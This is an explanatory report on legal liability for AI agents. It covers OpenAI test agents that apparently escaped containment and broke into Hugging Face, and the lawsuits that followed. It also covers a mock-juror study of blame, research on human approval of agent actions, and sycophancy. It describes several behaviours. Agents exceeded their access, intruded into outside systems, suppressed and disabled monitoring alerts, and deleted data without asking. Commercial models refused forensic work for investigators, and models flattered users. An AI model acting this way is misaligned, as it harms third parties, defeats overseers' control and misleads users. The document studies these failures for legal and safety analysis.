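Hugging Face had the same problem in July 2026, when AI agents broke into its systems and it did not know whose they were. The agents were OpenAI's and had left a test environment. Once OpenAI admitted this, there was less to argue about than after the PocketOS deletion, because OpenAI had built the model, set the task and run the agents itself. It could not blame a careless customer or supplier, as Cursor and Railway could. Hugging Face had worked with OpenAI before but had no part in the test, so it was in effect a third party.

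### How the two companies found out

The attack began on about 10 July, according to the court complaint described in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that California alleges about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days.

Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that AI agents had carried out the whole attack, but that the company did not know which model they used. It wrongly suggested either a commercial model whose safeguards someone had bypassed or an open-weight model with no restrictions. On 21 July, 11 days after the attack began, OpenAI announced that the agents were its own. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026)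 reports that OpenAI said it had learned of the attack from Hugging Face, days after it happened.

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion but could not tell whom to contact, while OpenAI, which could have switched the agents off, did not notice what they were doing. If OpenAI had kept quiet, Hugging Face might never have learned whom to sue. It had reported the intrusion to the police, but an investigator looking for a criminal would probably not start with an AI lab's internal tests.

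### What it cost Hugging Face

Hugging Face has published no figure for its losses. Its staff worked around the clock, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced passwords and keys, and hired outside forensic specialists. They also reconstructed the agents' actions from more than 17,000 recorded events. They first tried commercial AI models for this, but the models refused to process the attack data because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff then used an open-weight model on their own computers. Xinhua quotes a later Hugging Face statement that the agents had reached five customer datasets.

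Some of this spending would be hard to recover in any court. Hugging Face also closed the weaknesses that had let the agents in and improved its alarms, and OpenAI could argue that Hugging Face needed to do this work anyway.

In a post on 25 July, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI to release the records of what the agents had done and to provide $100 million worth of computing power (ITPro, *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*). Two days later OpenAI had agreed to neither request, according to *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI* (Constantin, 2026). Delangue asked for computing power instead of cash to help developers who use Hugging Face build defenses against such attacks, and the $100 million is not an estimate of the damage.

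On 31 July an interviewer asked Delangue whether Hugging Face would sue if OpenAI refused, and he replied, "We don't want to" (Novak, 2026, *Hugging Face Doesn’t Want to Sue OpenAI. It Does Want $100 Million*). He said the start-up had about 200 people and lacked the legal resources, and the will, to spend its time in court. He also called the attack a crime and said that companies should be accountable for such mistakes.

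Delangue was trying to settle the matter through negotiation, but he had just said publicly that he would rather not sue, and a victim's bargaining position depends largely on the threat of a lawsuit. He described "good conversations" with OpenAI, but the press reports on the later lawsuits mention no payment or gift of computing power.

### The attorneys general's letter

State attorneys general reacted first. In August, 15 of them, including those of Pennsylvania, Florida and Texas, wrote to OpenAI, asserting that it might have broken state and federal consumer protection and data privacy laws, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. They demanded that OpenAI keep every document about the incident and protect employees who report unlawful or harmful conduct. They also told it to stop the tests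 that had led to the breach until it showed it could run them safely, but they did not ask it to pay Hugging Face.

A letter like this has no legal force of its own, and its signatories do not have to prove anything, but it may matter later. Internal messages and employees' testimony are the most likely evidence of what OpenAI's managers knew before July, and a company that destroys documents after such a warning will find it hard to argue that the destruction was routine.

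Consumer protection law does not easily apply to the incident itself. The Pennsylvania office describes the model as one that OpenAI "released", but OpenAI says it was testing experimental models, so no consumer had bought or used them. A state would probably have to base its case on what OpenAI told the public about its safety practices, or on personal data the agents took.

### The suit under California's computer crime law

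On 29 September the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. Its founder, Tyler Whitmer, said LASST sued because Hugging Face, "the obvious potential plaintiff", was not acting. The defendants are OpenAI Group PBC, which runs the business, and the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls it.

LASST alleges that OpenAI broke California's Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act, which forbids knowingly accessing a computer without permission or causing such access. The act lets the computer's owner sue, but LASST did not own any of the computers. It therefore relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which lets a private plaintiff sue over a business practice that breaks another law if the plaintiff lost money or property because of the practice.

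LASST claims a loss of staff time, saying that its employees "diverted dozens of hours of work" to brief regulators, civil society groups and the public about the incident. In 2023 the California Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association whose staff had spent time responding to an insurer's policy. OpenAI can reply that nobody made LASST give the briefings, and it may well try to have the case dismissed on this point before a court considers what the agents did.

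Knowledge is the harder element. The federal hacking law requires intentional access, while California's requires only that the defendant acted knowingly, meaning that it was aware of the relevant facts, even if it did not aim at the result. It is not obvious who at OpenAI was aware of those facts. LASST alleges that the agents themselves knowingly entered Hugging Face's systems, and that OpenAI's employees or officers caused this "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*).

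As evidence of what the agents knew, LASST cites a report by the evaluator METR, which found that some agents' written reasoning described their conduct as "out of scope and unethical". The law normally treats a company as knowing what its employees learn at work, so if an engineer had written those words, they would be strong evidence against OpenAI. An agent is not legally an employee, and a court would have to decide whether a model's text can count as something the company knew. In the Singapore case about faulty cryptocurrency trades, the judges looked at the programmer's knowledge, not the program's. If a California court does the same, METR's finding will help only if LASST can show that somebody at OpenAI read the reasoning in time.

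LASST alleges that agents first reached the internet by 26 May and took control of an internal system on 26 June. OpenAI took that system offline on 5 July and restarted the tests on 7 July, three days before the attack on Hugging Face. If this is accurate, at least one OpenAI employee knew before the attack that the test environment had a serious problem. That is good evidence of carelessness, but knowing that agents have misbehaved inside the company is different from knowing that they are inside someone else's computers. OpenAI also says it learned of the attack from Hugging Face, which counts against actual knowledge.

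This explains why LASST also pleads willful blindness, which in US law usually means that someone believed a fact was highly probable and deliberately avoided confirming it. Restarting the tests two days after the shutdown might support that claim. But the engineers may have restarted them because they mistakenly thought they had fixed the fault, which would not be willful blindness.

LASST also cites the California law that stops a defendant from blaming an AI system's autonomy, but even with that law, LASST still lacks proof that anyone at OpenAI knew. OpenAI may also point out that the law refers to harm "to the plaintiff", and the plaintiff here is a nonprofit that gave some briefings.

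LASST asks for injunctions and its legal fees, but no damages. One injunction would forbid OpenAI from "knowingly accessing or causing to be accessed" any computer without authorization, whether directly or through its agents. The law already forbids this, but a company that disobeys an injunction is in contempt of court, which a judge can punish without a new lawsuit. The word "knowingly" weakens the order. If the events of July happened again and OpenAI again found out only afterwards, it could argue that it had not disobeyed. An order to meet specific standards of isolation and monitoring would be easier to enforce. LASST's request for a broader ban on unfair practices could lead to such an order, if a judge were willing to write one.

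### California's suit

On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the same two defendants in the same court. Bonta does not need to show a loss of his own, because the Unfair Competition Law lets the attorney general sue on the public's behalf. His two main claims are that OpenAI misled the public about its safety practices and that its testing is a public nuisance.

A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with rights that a community or a large number of people share, such as a factory's fumes drifting over a town. An attack on one company does not obviously qualify, so Bonta's complaint covers much more than Hugging Face. He alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to his investigators that it lost control of agents during tests in more than 80 incidents. According to Stanciuc, the complaint lists incidents at RubyGems, a library of shared code, and at the Wikimedia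 Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, and alleges that agents took data from Australian government websites. OpenAI has warned dozens of organizations that its agents entered their systems, and Bonta alleges that some agents reached employee records with names, birth dates and addresses.

California's courts have been fairly receptive to nuisance claims against companies. In 2017 an appeals court held three companies liable for promoting lead paint for use in homes, relying on evidence that they had known it was dangerous. Courts elsewhere have been more cautious, and in 2021 Oklahoma's highest court refused to apply nuisance law to the marketing of opioid painkillers. OpenAI could argue that hacking violates the private rights of each victim, however many there are, rather than a right that the public shares.

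The lead paint case also suggests why Bonta writes so much about knowledge. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) quotes him calling the attack "entirely foreseeable" and saying that OpenAI tested models "it knew to be dangerous" in a flawed environment without proper oversight. This is easier to prove than LASST's allegation, because Bonta needs to show that OpenAI knew its tests were dangerous, but not that anyone knew the agents were inside Hugging Face. The earlier incidents are useful evidence that OpenAI knew of the danger, as long as it had learned about them by the time it ran the July tests.

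The claim that OpenAI misled the public requires even less proof. Under the Unfair Competition Law, a statement can be fraudulent if it is likely to deceive people, whether or not the company meant it to. Bonta alleges that OpenAI publicly disclosed only 27 of the 80 or more incidents. That gap looks bad but doesn't prove deception, because OpenAI may still have been investigating some incidents or may have thought them too minor to publish. The court would need to compare what OpenAI said about its safety with what it knew at the time.

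Even a state has had difficulty finding that out. Bonta's office served a subpoena on OpenAI on 30 September, and he alleges the company answered with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office. A private victim cannot issue a subpoena before suing, so Hugging Face would have had to file a claim before looking for the evidence.

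### What the remedies would do for the victim

The California Attorney General's Office announced Bonta's suit in *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), which says that the public "should not be forced to bear the cost" of protecting itself from OpenAI's experiments. LASST similarly accuses OpenAI of "externalizing the harms of its unsafe decision-making", meaning that other people pay for them. Yet neither suit is likely to repay Hugging Face for the cost it bore in July.

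| Remedy | Who seeks it | What determines its size | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injunction | LASST and California | Not a sum of money | Possible future victims |
| Abatement of the nuisance | California | The cost of removing the danger | The public |
| Civil penalties | California | The number of violations | Public funds |
| Surrender of profits | California | What OpenAI gained | Not necessarily a victim |
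| Restitution | California | What OpenAI wrongly obtained | Whoever it obtained it from |
| Damages | Neither | What the victim lost | The victim |

Restitution comes closest to compensation, but it returns money or property that the defendant obtained from someone. OpenAI did not receive the money Hugging Face spent on engineers and forensic specialists. Abatement would not help much either. In the lead paint case, the companies had to pay to remove the danger from homes, not to compensate children the paint had already poisoned. OpenAI may also have made almost no profit from a failed internal test.

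The civil penalties could be trivial or enormous. They are up to $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If the court counted one violation for each of 80 incidents, the two defendants would owe at most

80 × $2,500 × 2 = $400,000.

If the court counted one violation for each of the 700 agents, the defendants would owe up to $3.5 million. California courts have sometimes counted one for every person who received a misleading statement. A million such people would raise the maximum to $5 billion, although judges can set a much lower penalty for each violation. OpenAI therefore probably stands to lose more money from the claim about its public statements than from the intrusion.

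Hugging Face could seek compensation itself. California's computer crime law lets the owner of a computer recover its losses from an intrusion, including the reasonable cost of checking what the intruder altered or damaged. That would cover much of the work in July, and it would avoid the rule against recovering purely financial losses in negligence. Owners generally have three years to sue. Hugging Face would still have to prove that OpenAI acted knowingly, which is the same difficulty LASST faces, and it would have to pay lawyers. Although Hugging Face has the best claim to compensation, it also has the least interest in suing, because it is a company of 200 people that hopes to keep working with OpenAI, so Delangue's reluctance is easy to understand.

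A victim may still benefit indirectly if California wins, because findings about what OpenAI knew could make a later private claim cheaper to prove or give OpenAI a reason to settle.

### OpenAI's replies and what it changed

OpenAI called LASST's suit "completely without merit" but accepted that the incident was serious. It has substantial arguments on LASST's standing and on the question of knowledge. Its response to California's suit was milder. A spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit appeared to single out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

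That is partly true. OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to check its records, and on 30 July it disclosed incidents of its own. Lotz also mentions reports of tens of thousands of possible cases of problematic behavior by agents. An injunction against OpenAI would not bind the other laboratories. But a company can't usually defend itself by showing that its competitors did the same, and Bonta's claim about misleading statements concerns what OpenAI itself told the public. A danger common to the whole industry would be a better argument for a general rule than for dismissing the case.

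OpenAI also has a reasonable explanation for one of the more damaging allegations, LASST's complaint that the company ran the tests without the filters that stop its public products from carrying out cyberattacks. Testers would learn little about how dangerous a model can be if filters blocked the dangerous behavior. Removing the filters was defensible, but it made isolation and monitoring more important, and both failed.

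In July OpenAI had promised a review with outside advisers and a public technical report, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). The technical report appeared on 26 August, along with METR's independent report. This partly met Delangue's first request, although a report is not the complete records. OpenAI also said it was building more isolated test environments, further restricting internet access and adding monitoring. Pusateri later mentioned a framework for identifying when agents depart from the company's instructions or goals.

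OpenAI announced the safeguards before either suit, so no court made it adopt them. Publicity, the attorneys general and the wish to avoid another such incident may all have contributed to the decision. It is harder to judge whether the safeguards are enough. Bonta notes that OpenAI reported in early October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. A month later, OpenAI published research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise.

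These publications helped the people suing OpenAI. Much of LASST's account of the attack comes from OpenAI's technical report and METR's, and Bonta cites the later disclosures as evidence of continuing danger. A developer that investigated and published less would give plaintiffs less evidence, so such lawsuits could discourage candor. Bonta's claim about the undisclosed incidents could have the opposite effect if it succeeds, because companies could also be penalized for staying silent, at least if they had assured the public that their tests were safe.

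## Where blame goes when the agent cannot carry it

There was little doubt about whom to blame for the attack on Hugging Face, but most agent errors involve more parties. The developer, the user and even the victim may have been careless, and in the United States a jury may have to decide what percentage of the fault belongs to each. Some jurors will also want to blame the agent. The law does not allow that, so they have to assign the agent's share to someone else.

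*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested where that share of the blame goes. The paper uses "blame leakage" to mean the shift of blame from an AI system to users or victims once people learn that the system cannot bear fault.

### The mock-juror experiment

Nguyen and colleagues recruited 199 US residents online and taught them a simplified version of the negligence test. Each participant then judged two of four invented cases. In all four, the victim lost $100,000 and sued both the user of an AI system and the company behind it. The researchers call this company the deployer, but "developer" is clearer because the company also developed the system.

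The data-loss case is the closest to PocketOS. Mr. V, who owns an online electronics store, manages a server he shares with his neighbor Mr. U, who owns a restaurant. Mr. V has ignored two emails recommending free backups and clear file labels. Mr. U gives an AI system the server password and asks it to fix his slow website, but doesn't mention that the server also holds Mr. V's data. The system finds the server is full. Because food-delivery complaints have a two-day limit, it assumes that order records more than a week old are useless and deletes them without asking. Most of them belong to the electronics store.

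In the first phase, participants divided the fault among the victim, the developer, the user and the AI system. In the second, the researchers told them that the system was not a legal person and could not bear fault, and participants divided the fault again among the other three. In the third, they learned how courts turn percentages into money and divided the fault once more, while a calculator showed what the victim could recover.

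Of the 190 participants who passed the attention checks in both of their cases, 69 (36 percent) assigned some fault to the AI system at least once. The system received some fault in 25 percent of all judgments, but the rate varied widely between cases.

| Case | What happened | Judgments that blamed the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Leaked manuscript | An editor uploaded a friend's unpublished novel, and the AI later reproduced parts of it for strangers | 39.6% |
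| Data loss | The AI deleted a neighbor's business records | 37.1% |
| Fake kidnapping | A scammer used a fan's cloned recordings of an influencer's voice to trick her husband | 15.6% |
| Weight-loss plan | A man with a kidney condition followed an AI diet and a friend's advice to fast | 9.5% |

Part of this difference comes from the study's design, because only the first two of the four case descriptions made the developer's product a cause of the harm. In the data-loss case, one participant gave the AI 65 percent of the fault because it had deleted the data "without checking with anyone first", and saw no separate reason to blame the developer. Another gave the AI 35 percent but added that it could delete files only if the developer's settings allowed this. Participants who believed that AI systems have more self-control or feelings gave the AI hardly any more fault than the others did.

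### Why the estimate runs from 27 to 73 percent

In the leaked-manuscript case, three participants initially assigned 10 percent of the fault to the victim, 40 to the developer, 35 to the user and 15 to the AI. After the researchers removed the AI, one participant gave all 15 of its points to the developer. Another assigned 12 percent to the victim, 47 to the developer and 41 to the user, while the third assigned them 25, 30 and 45 percent, respectively.

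Whether any blame leaked when the participant answered 12, 47 and 41 depends on what we compare the answer with. If the developer should absorb the AI's whole share, as an employer absorbs an employee's, then eight points leaked, two to the victim and six to the user. By this absolute measure, blame leaked in 71 (73 percent) of the 97 judgments that had blamed the AI.

But the participant may simply have dropped the AI and scaled up the other shares in proportion. The victim's 10 percent then becomes

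10 × 100 / (100 − 15) = 11.8 percent,

and the same calculation gives the developer 47.1 percent and the user 41.2. Rounded, these are exactly the participant's answers. By this proportional measure, only the participant who answered 25, 30 and 45 leaked blame. Such leakage occurred in 26 of 95 judgments, or 27 percent. (The calculation is impossible for the two judgments that had given the AI all the fault.)

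The higher figure depends on a view about who ought to pay that Nguyen and colleagues use as a reference but do not fully endorse. The lower figure is better evidence that removing the AI changes how people compare the remaining parties. The victim gained blame in 40 judgments by the absolute measure and in 13 by the proportional one. Because people assigned the AI no blame in three-quarters of all judgments, leakage of either kind to any party affected about 18 percent of all judgments by the absolute measure and 7 percent by the proportional one.

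### What a few points cost the victim

Most US states reduce a victim's damages in proportion to the victim's own fault, a rule called comparative negligence. A victim who lost $100,000 and bears 12 percent of the fault can recover $88,000. Maryland and a few other jurisdictions still apply contributory negligence, under which a victim who bears even 1 percent of the fault recovers nothing. Some states compromise by reducing damages for victims who bear less than 50 percent of the fault and allowing no recovery for the rest.

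The court must also divide the remaining sum between the defendants. Under several liability, defendants owe only their own shares, while under joint and several liability each can owe the whole sum. In some states, a defendant owes the whole sum only if it bears most of the fault. These rules matter most when the user has no money. The table applies them, under comparative negligence, to the three participants' final answers.

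| Fault of victim / developer / user | User can pay | User has no money, several liability | User has no money, joint and several liability | User has no money, joint and several liability only from 51% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 / 55 / 35 | $90,000 | $55,000 | $90,000 | $90,000 |
| 12 / 47 / 41 | $88,000 | $47,000 | $88,000 | $47,000 |
| 25 / 30 / 45 | $75,000 | $30,000 | $75,000 | $30,000 |

If the user can pay, the difference between the first two answers costs the victim $2,000. If the user has no money and the state has a 51 percent threshold, the difference costs the victim $43,000, because the developer's share falls from 55 to 47 percent, which is below the threshold. Under contributory negligence, the victim would get nothing in any row. If the juror would otherwise have found the victim blameless, shifting a single percentage point of blame to the victim would cost the victim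 $100,000.

In the data-loss case, participants gave Mr. V an average of 41.2 percent of the fault after the AI was no longer an option, so he could recover $58,800 under comparative negligence. Leakage may account for little of that share, since the researchers wrote the case to make him look about half responsible and the average includes people who never blamed the AI. The paper does not report leakage for each case. Mr. V's average share is close to the 50 percent limit, at which he would recover nothing. In the groups used to study that limit, 17 of 51 judgments gave him between 50 and 70 percent. A business that kept no separate backups could face the same problem before a real jury, even if it had never used the agent that deleted its data.

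### A proposed exception

Nguyen and colleagues suggest that legislators apply joint and several liability when two or more parties carelessly deploy or use generative AI and unintentionally cause a single harm. Nevada and Oregon, which generally use several liability for negligence, already make exceptions for some kinds of pollution.

The third phase found little evidence that jurors would invent some fault for a rich developer to make sure the victim gets paid. Participants who had learned about a rule with a sharp cut-off moved fault across the cut-off in 10 of 258 judgments, compared with 3 of 131 in the comparison group. A few of the moves look deliberate. One participant gave almost the same reasons as before but lowered Mr. V's fault from 50 to 49 percent, which raised his damages from nothing to $51,000.

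The exception would protect victims from a user who cannot pay, but only if the jury also found the developer careless. It would not restore money that victims lost because blame shifted to them. In 23 of the 97 judgments that had blamed the AI, only the victim gained blame by the absolute measure, so the exception would not help at all.

Adding the agent's share of fault to the developer's would keep it from shifting to either party. Courts already add an employee's share to the employer's. In a Pennsylvania case, a jury assigned 19 percent of the fault to an employee and 45 percent to the employer. The court added the two, and the total of 64 percent passed the state's 60 percent threshold for joint and several liability. To do the same for agents, courts or legislators would first have to accept the analogy with employees, which the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce rejected for English law.

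The experiment is too limited to settle which reform is best. All participants had university degrees. They read one paragraph per case, along with short statements of what each party could or should have done, but heard no lawyers and did not deliberate. No group divided the fault twice with the AI still on the list, so some of the apparent leakage may come from participants changing their minds. Listing the AI as a possible culprit, which a real verdict form would not do, may also have encouraged participants to blame it.

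### The moral crumple zone

Users gained blame slightly more often than victims did, which fits an older observation about accidents with automated machines. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares the operator of such a machine to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. The nearest person takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, and the technology's reputation is protected.

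One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, and its other readings suggested there was too much water, so the operators switched off the emergency pumps. Managers had known for weeks about the clogging that started the accident, but newspapers mainly blamed human error.

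In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while a safety driver sat at the wheel. Within days the local police chief said Uber was probably not at fault. Federal investigators later reported that the software had misidentified the pedestrian and that the car's own emergency braking was off whenever Uber's software was driving. Prosecutors declined to charge Uber, but the driver, whom police accused of watching a television show, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. The driver could have prevented the death by watching the road, so some blame was justified, but it fell on one person for a failure with several causes.

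The nearest person does not always take the blame. In the 1980s, software errors caused the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, to give patients massive overdoses, and victims sued the manufacturer. Elish points out that the technicians could not have seen the malfunction, and that investigators had months to find the cause before the press reported it. An operator is more likely to be blamed when the accident becomes public immediately and the operator seems to have had a chance to stop it. Elish studied perceptions of blame, not legal liability, but juries rely partly on such perceptions when they assign percentages of fault.

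### Whether reviewers can catch an agent's errors

A company can put an employee in this position by asking them to approve an agent's actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command, and testers refused it 13.6 percent of the time. The refusal rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

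Anthropic published these figures to justify making the automated check the default. The testers were also working in a practice environment, where a mistake would have few consequences for them. But in ordinary use, customers approve 97 percent of requests. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the percentage alone does not prove that customers are careless. Anthropic still advises customers to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

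Developers admit to similar habits with their own work. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents and found that 64 percent often approved at least one type of action without close review. Even among those who carefully reviewed most or all of their agents' code, the figure was 61 percent. Sixty-nine percent agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code, and only 20 percent logged or audited what their agents did.

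Experience may make reviewers less careful. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code that agents submitted to public projects in 2025. As reviewers gained experience with agents, the share of submissions they approved rose from 27.9 to 42.4 percent, and the number of comments per review fell by 22 percent. Over the same months, the approval rate for code written by people fell. Yu and colleagues think habit is the most likely explanation, but they cannot rule out that the agents improved, in which case it would be sensible for reviewers to relax somewhat.

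Reading an approval request carefully does not help much if the request leaves out what matters. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzed 290 reports about agents and files, and user review contributed to the problem in 105 of them. In 80, the user had allowed the agent to act without asking. In 31, some of which were also among the 80, the request showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, a user who approves a command to run a script approves everything in the script without seeing it.

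A clearer display can help people find an agent's errors faster without clearly improving how well they judge its answers. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies with 12 people each. In the first, people used an agent to calculate what a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium, and 10 of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six attempts the agent could not find the child's price and estimated it, and only three of those users noticed. The last study tested a new display that listed the agent's assumptions and linked them to the evidence. People found errors faster with it, but they judged 77 percent of answers correctly, against 73 percent with the old display, a difference too small to mean much with 12 people. They were also more confident when they accepted a wrong answer,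 averaging 4.8 out of 7 with the new display and 3.6 with the old one.

These reviewers were looking for errors that were visible in the records. An agent that tells users what they want to hear can make errors even harder to notice.

### Lawyers who did not check

Courts regularly punish lawyers who file documents citing cases that an AI system invented. In November 2026, the Supreme Court of Ohio indefinitely suspended a lawyer for dishonesty about four such cases and for other violations (Court News Ohio, *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations*, 2026). A federal judge in New York ordered another lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered his false citations (Law360, *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*). A Florida lawyer was fined and referred to the bar after an appeals court found at least 46 AI errors in the lawyer's filings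 (Law360 Pulse, *Fla. Attorney Fined, Referred To Bar For Unapologetic AI Use*).

These lawyers were not in a moral crumple zone, because a lawyer can look up a case in minutes and can choose not to file the document. The invented cases were also text that somebody could check before it had any effect, unlike a command that deletes a database.

A Delaware case comes closer to the position of someone approving an agent's actions. A federal magistrate judge found that three lawyers had broken professional rules over invented legal authorities, but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two of them. The third, the local lawyer, said that he received the document at the last minute and took responsibility anyway, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*. His lack of time and his candor may have helped him avoid a sanction.

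In Canadian HR Reporter's *‘It was the AI, not me’* (2026), a lawyer discusses how and when to hold employees accountable for AI errors. Employers rarely publish disciplinary decisions, so it is hard to know how often employees lose their jobs over an agent's mistake.

### What a named person needs

The survey by Wu and colleagues gives some reason to doubt that people will supervise agents carefully because their jobs are at stake. Many companies would rely on that assumption to argue that one named employee should answer for each agent. Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem with agents were more likely to approve actions without close review, 70 percent against 43 percent of the others. Developers of systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm also did so more often than other developers, for six of the seven types of action. Heavy users may both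 hear of more problems and approve more actions, though the first difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. The researchers did not ask whether anyone expected to be punished for a mistake, so the survey does not directly test whether the risk of losing a job makes people careful.

*A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) argues that an accountable person needs both something to lose and room to decide. Someone in a moral crumple zone has something to lose but no room to decide. In practice, room to decide requires at least authority, time and information.

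The reviewer must be able to refuse an action, stop the agent and narrow its permissions, even if this delays the work. An employee who can refuse only by missing a deadline set by their own manager has little real authority.

Whether a reviewer has enough time depends mostly on how many approvals the agents request. Suppose an agent asks for approval 200 times a day and a proper check takes two minutes. The checks would take nearly seven hours, leaving the reviewer time for almost nothing else. With three such agents, the job would be impossible, even under threat of dismissal. Elsayed and Jones (2026), in *Agentic Explainability at Scale*, report that some companies have thousands of agents and that their interviewees doubted whether deployers could oversee every one. Both researchers work for Credo AI, which sells software for governing AI, but the calculation above supports the interviewees'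 doubts.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) warns that overseers who receive too many requests may start approving them by habit, so reviewers need fewer of them. A company could let harmless actions through and require human review only for those that are expensive or impossible to undo. Anthropic's users rejected 39 percent of the plans their agents proposed but only 3 percent of individual requests. Some of those rejections surely reflect taste, but people seem to use their judgment when a decision is large enough to understand.

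For each of the remaining requests, the reviewer needs to know what the action will change, whether anyone can reverse it and whose data it affects. If the agent at PocketOS had asked for approval, Crane could not have learned from the command alone that the volume held live customer data and its backups. The aquarium study and its successors suggest that even good information would not make a reviewer reliable, so a company that depends on human approval also needs backups and limits on what the agent can do.

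Records of who approved what are not enough. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) acknowledges that documented plans and inspections can make it look as though someone is in control when nobody is. Such records could even hurt the reviewer in court, because a jury would see that the reviewer approved the harmful command but might not learn that it was their 180th approval that day.

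If a company wants to name someone who is able to be careful, the person who sets an agent's permissions is usually a better choice than the one who approves its commands, because the person who sets permissions makes a few decisions in advance and has time to investigate them. The manager who decides how many agents each reviewer must watch should also be responsible for that number.

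## How sycophancy produces errors that users do not catch

A reviewer with enough authority, time and information can still miss an error that agrees with what they already believe. Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or please the user at the expense of accuracy, makes such errors more common. Suppose an engineer suspects that a faulty database is slowing down a website, when the real cause is the network. If an agent blames the database, the engineer has little reason to look further. If it blamed the web server instead, the engineer would probably ask for evidence, and would be much more likely to catch the error.

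### How training comes to reward agreement

Developers train models partly on ratings from people who compare two answers or click a thumbs-up button. These raters mostly prefer correct answers when they can check them. Otherwise they have to go by how an answer sounds, and one that confirms their own view tends to sound right. Training then makes such answers more common, probably most of all when users can't tell whether they are true.

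*Helpful, harmless, honest?* describes sycophancy as helpfulness taken to an extreme, since assuming the user is right is an easy way to seem helpful. According to *The Patient–AI Relationship in Obsessive–Compulsive and Related Disorders*, Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in five commercial assistants across four kinds of task and concluded that training probably caused it.

Human ratings explain only part of sycophancy. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) tested 13 versions of openly available models at successive stages of training. Even the base models, which had only learned to predict text, shifted their answers toward a claim in the prompt. Every version with further training dropped earlier answers when the user objected, which the base models rarely did. When the objection named an alternative, most of the further-trained models gave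 up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones. Better ratings might therefore make models stand by their answers when users object, but the models would probably still defer somewhat to what the user asserts at the start.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model, and four days later it began withdrawing the update. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

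OpenAI's update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to the signals used to score the model's answers in training. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. This early assessment doesn't establish how much the clicks contributed.

OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the update. The automated test results looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new model liked it. Some expert testers said that its behavior felt "slightly off", but the company had no test for sycophancy that could block a release, and it decided to trust the users. User approval was thus used twice, first as a training signal and then as evidence that the training had worked. If users like flattery, a trial that measures what they like can't show that a model flatters them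 too much.

OpenAI later called this "the wrong call" and promised to test for sycophancy before future releases. Willison's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* quotes the company's first statement, which admitted that it "focused too much on short-term feedback". ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, so one training decision could affect many people at once.

### Why people trust an agreeable answer

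Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested whether people still question answers they like. They first compared 11 models with people. On general requests for advice, people endorsed what the user had done or planned to do in 39 percent of cases, and the models' average was apparently 48 percentage points higher. (The paper calls the difference "48%", but its chart measures it from the human rate.) The models also sided with the writer in 51 percent of 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong. The Decoder reported one case in which someone had left trash hanging on a tree in a park without bins. Reddit users said to take it home, while GPT-4o praised the person's intention to clean up.

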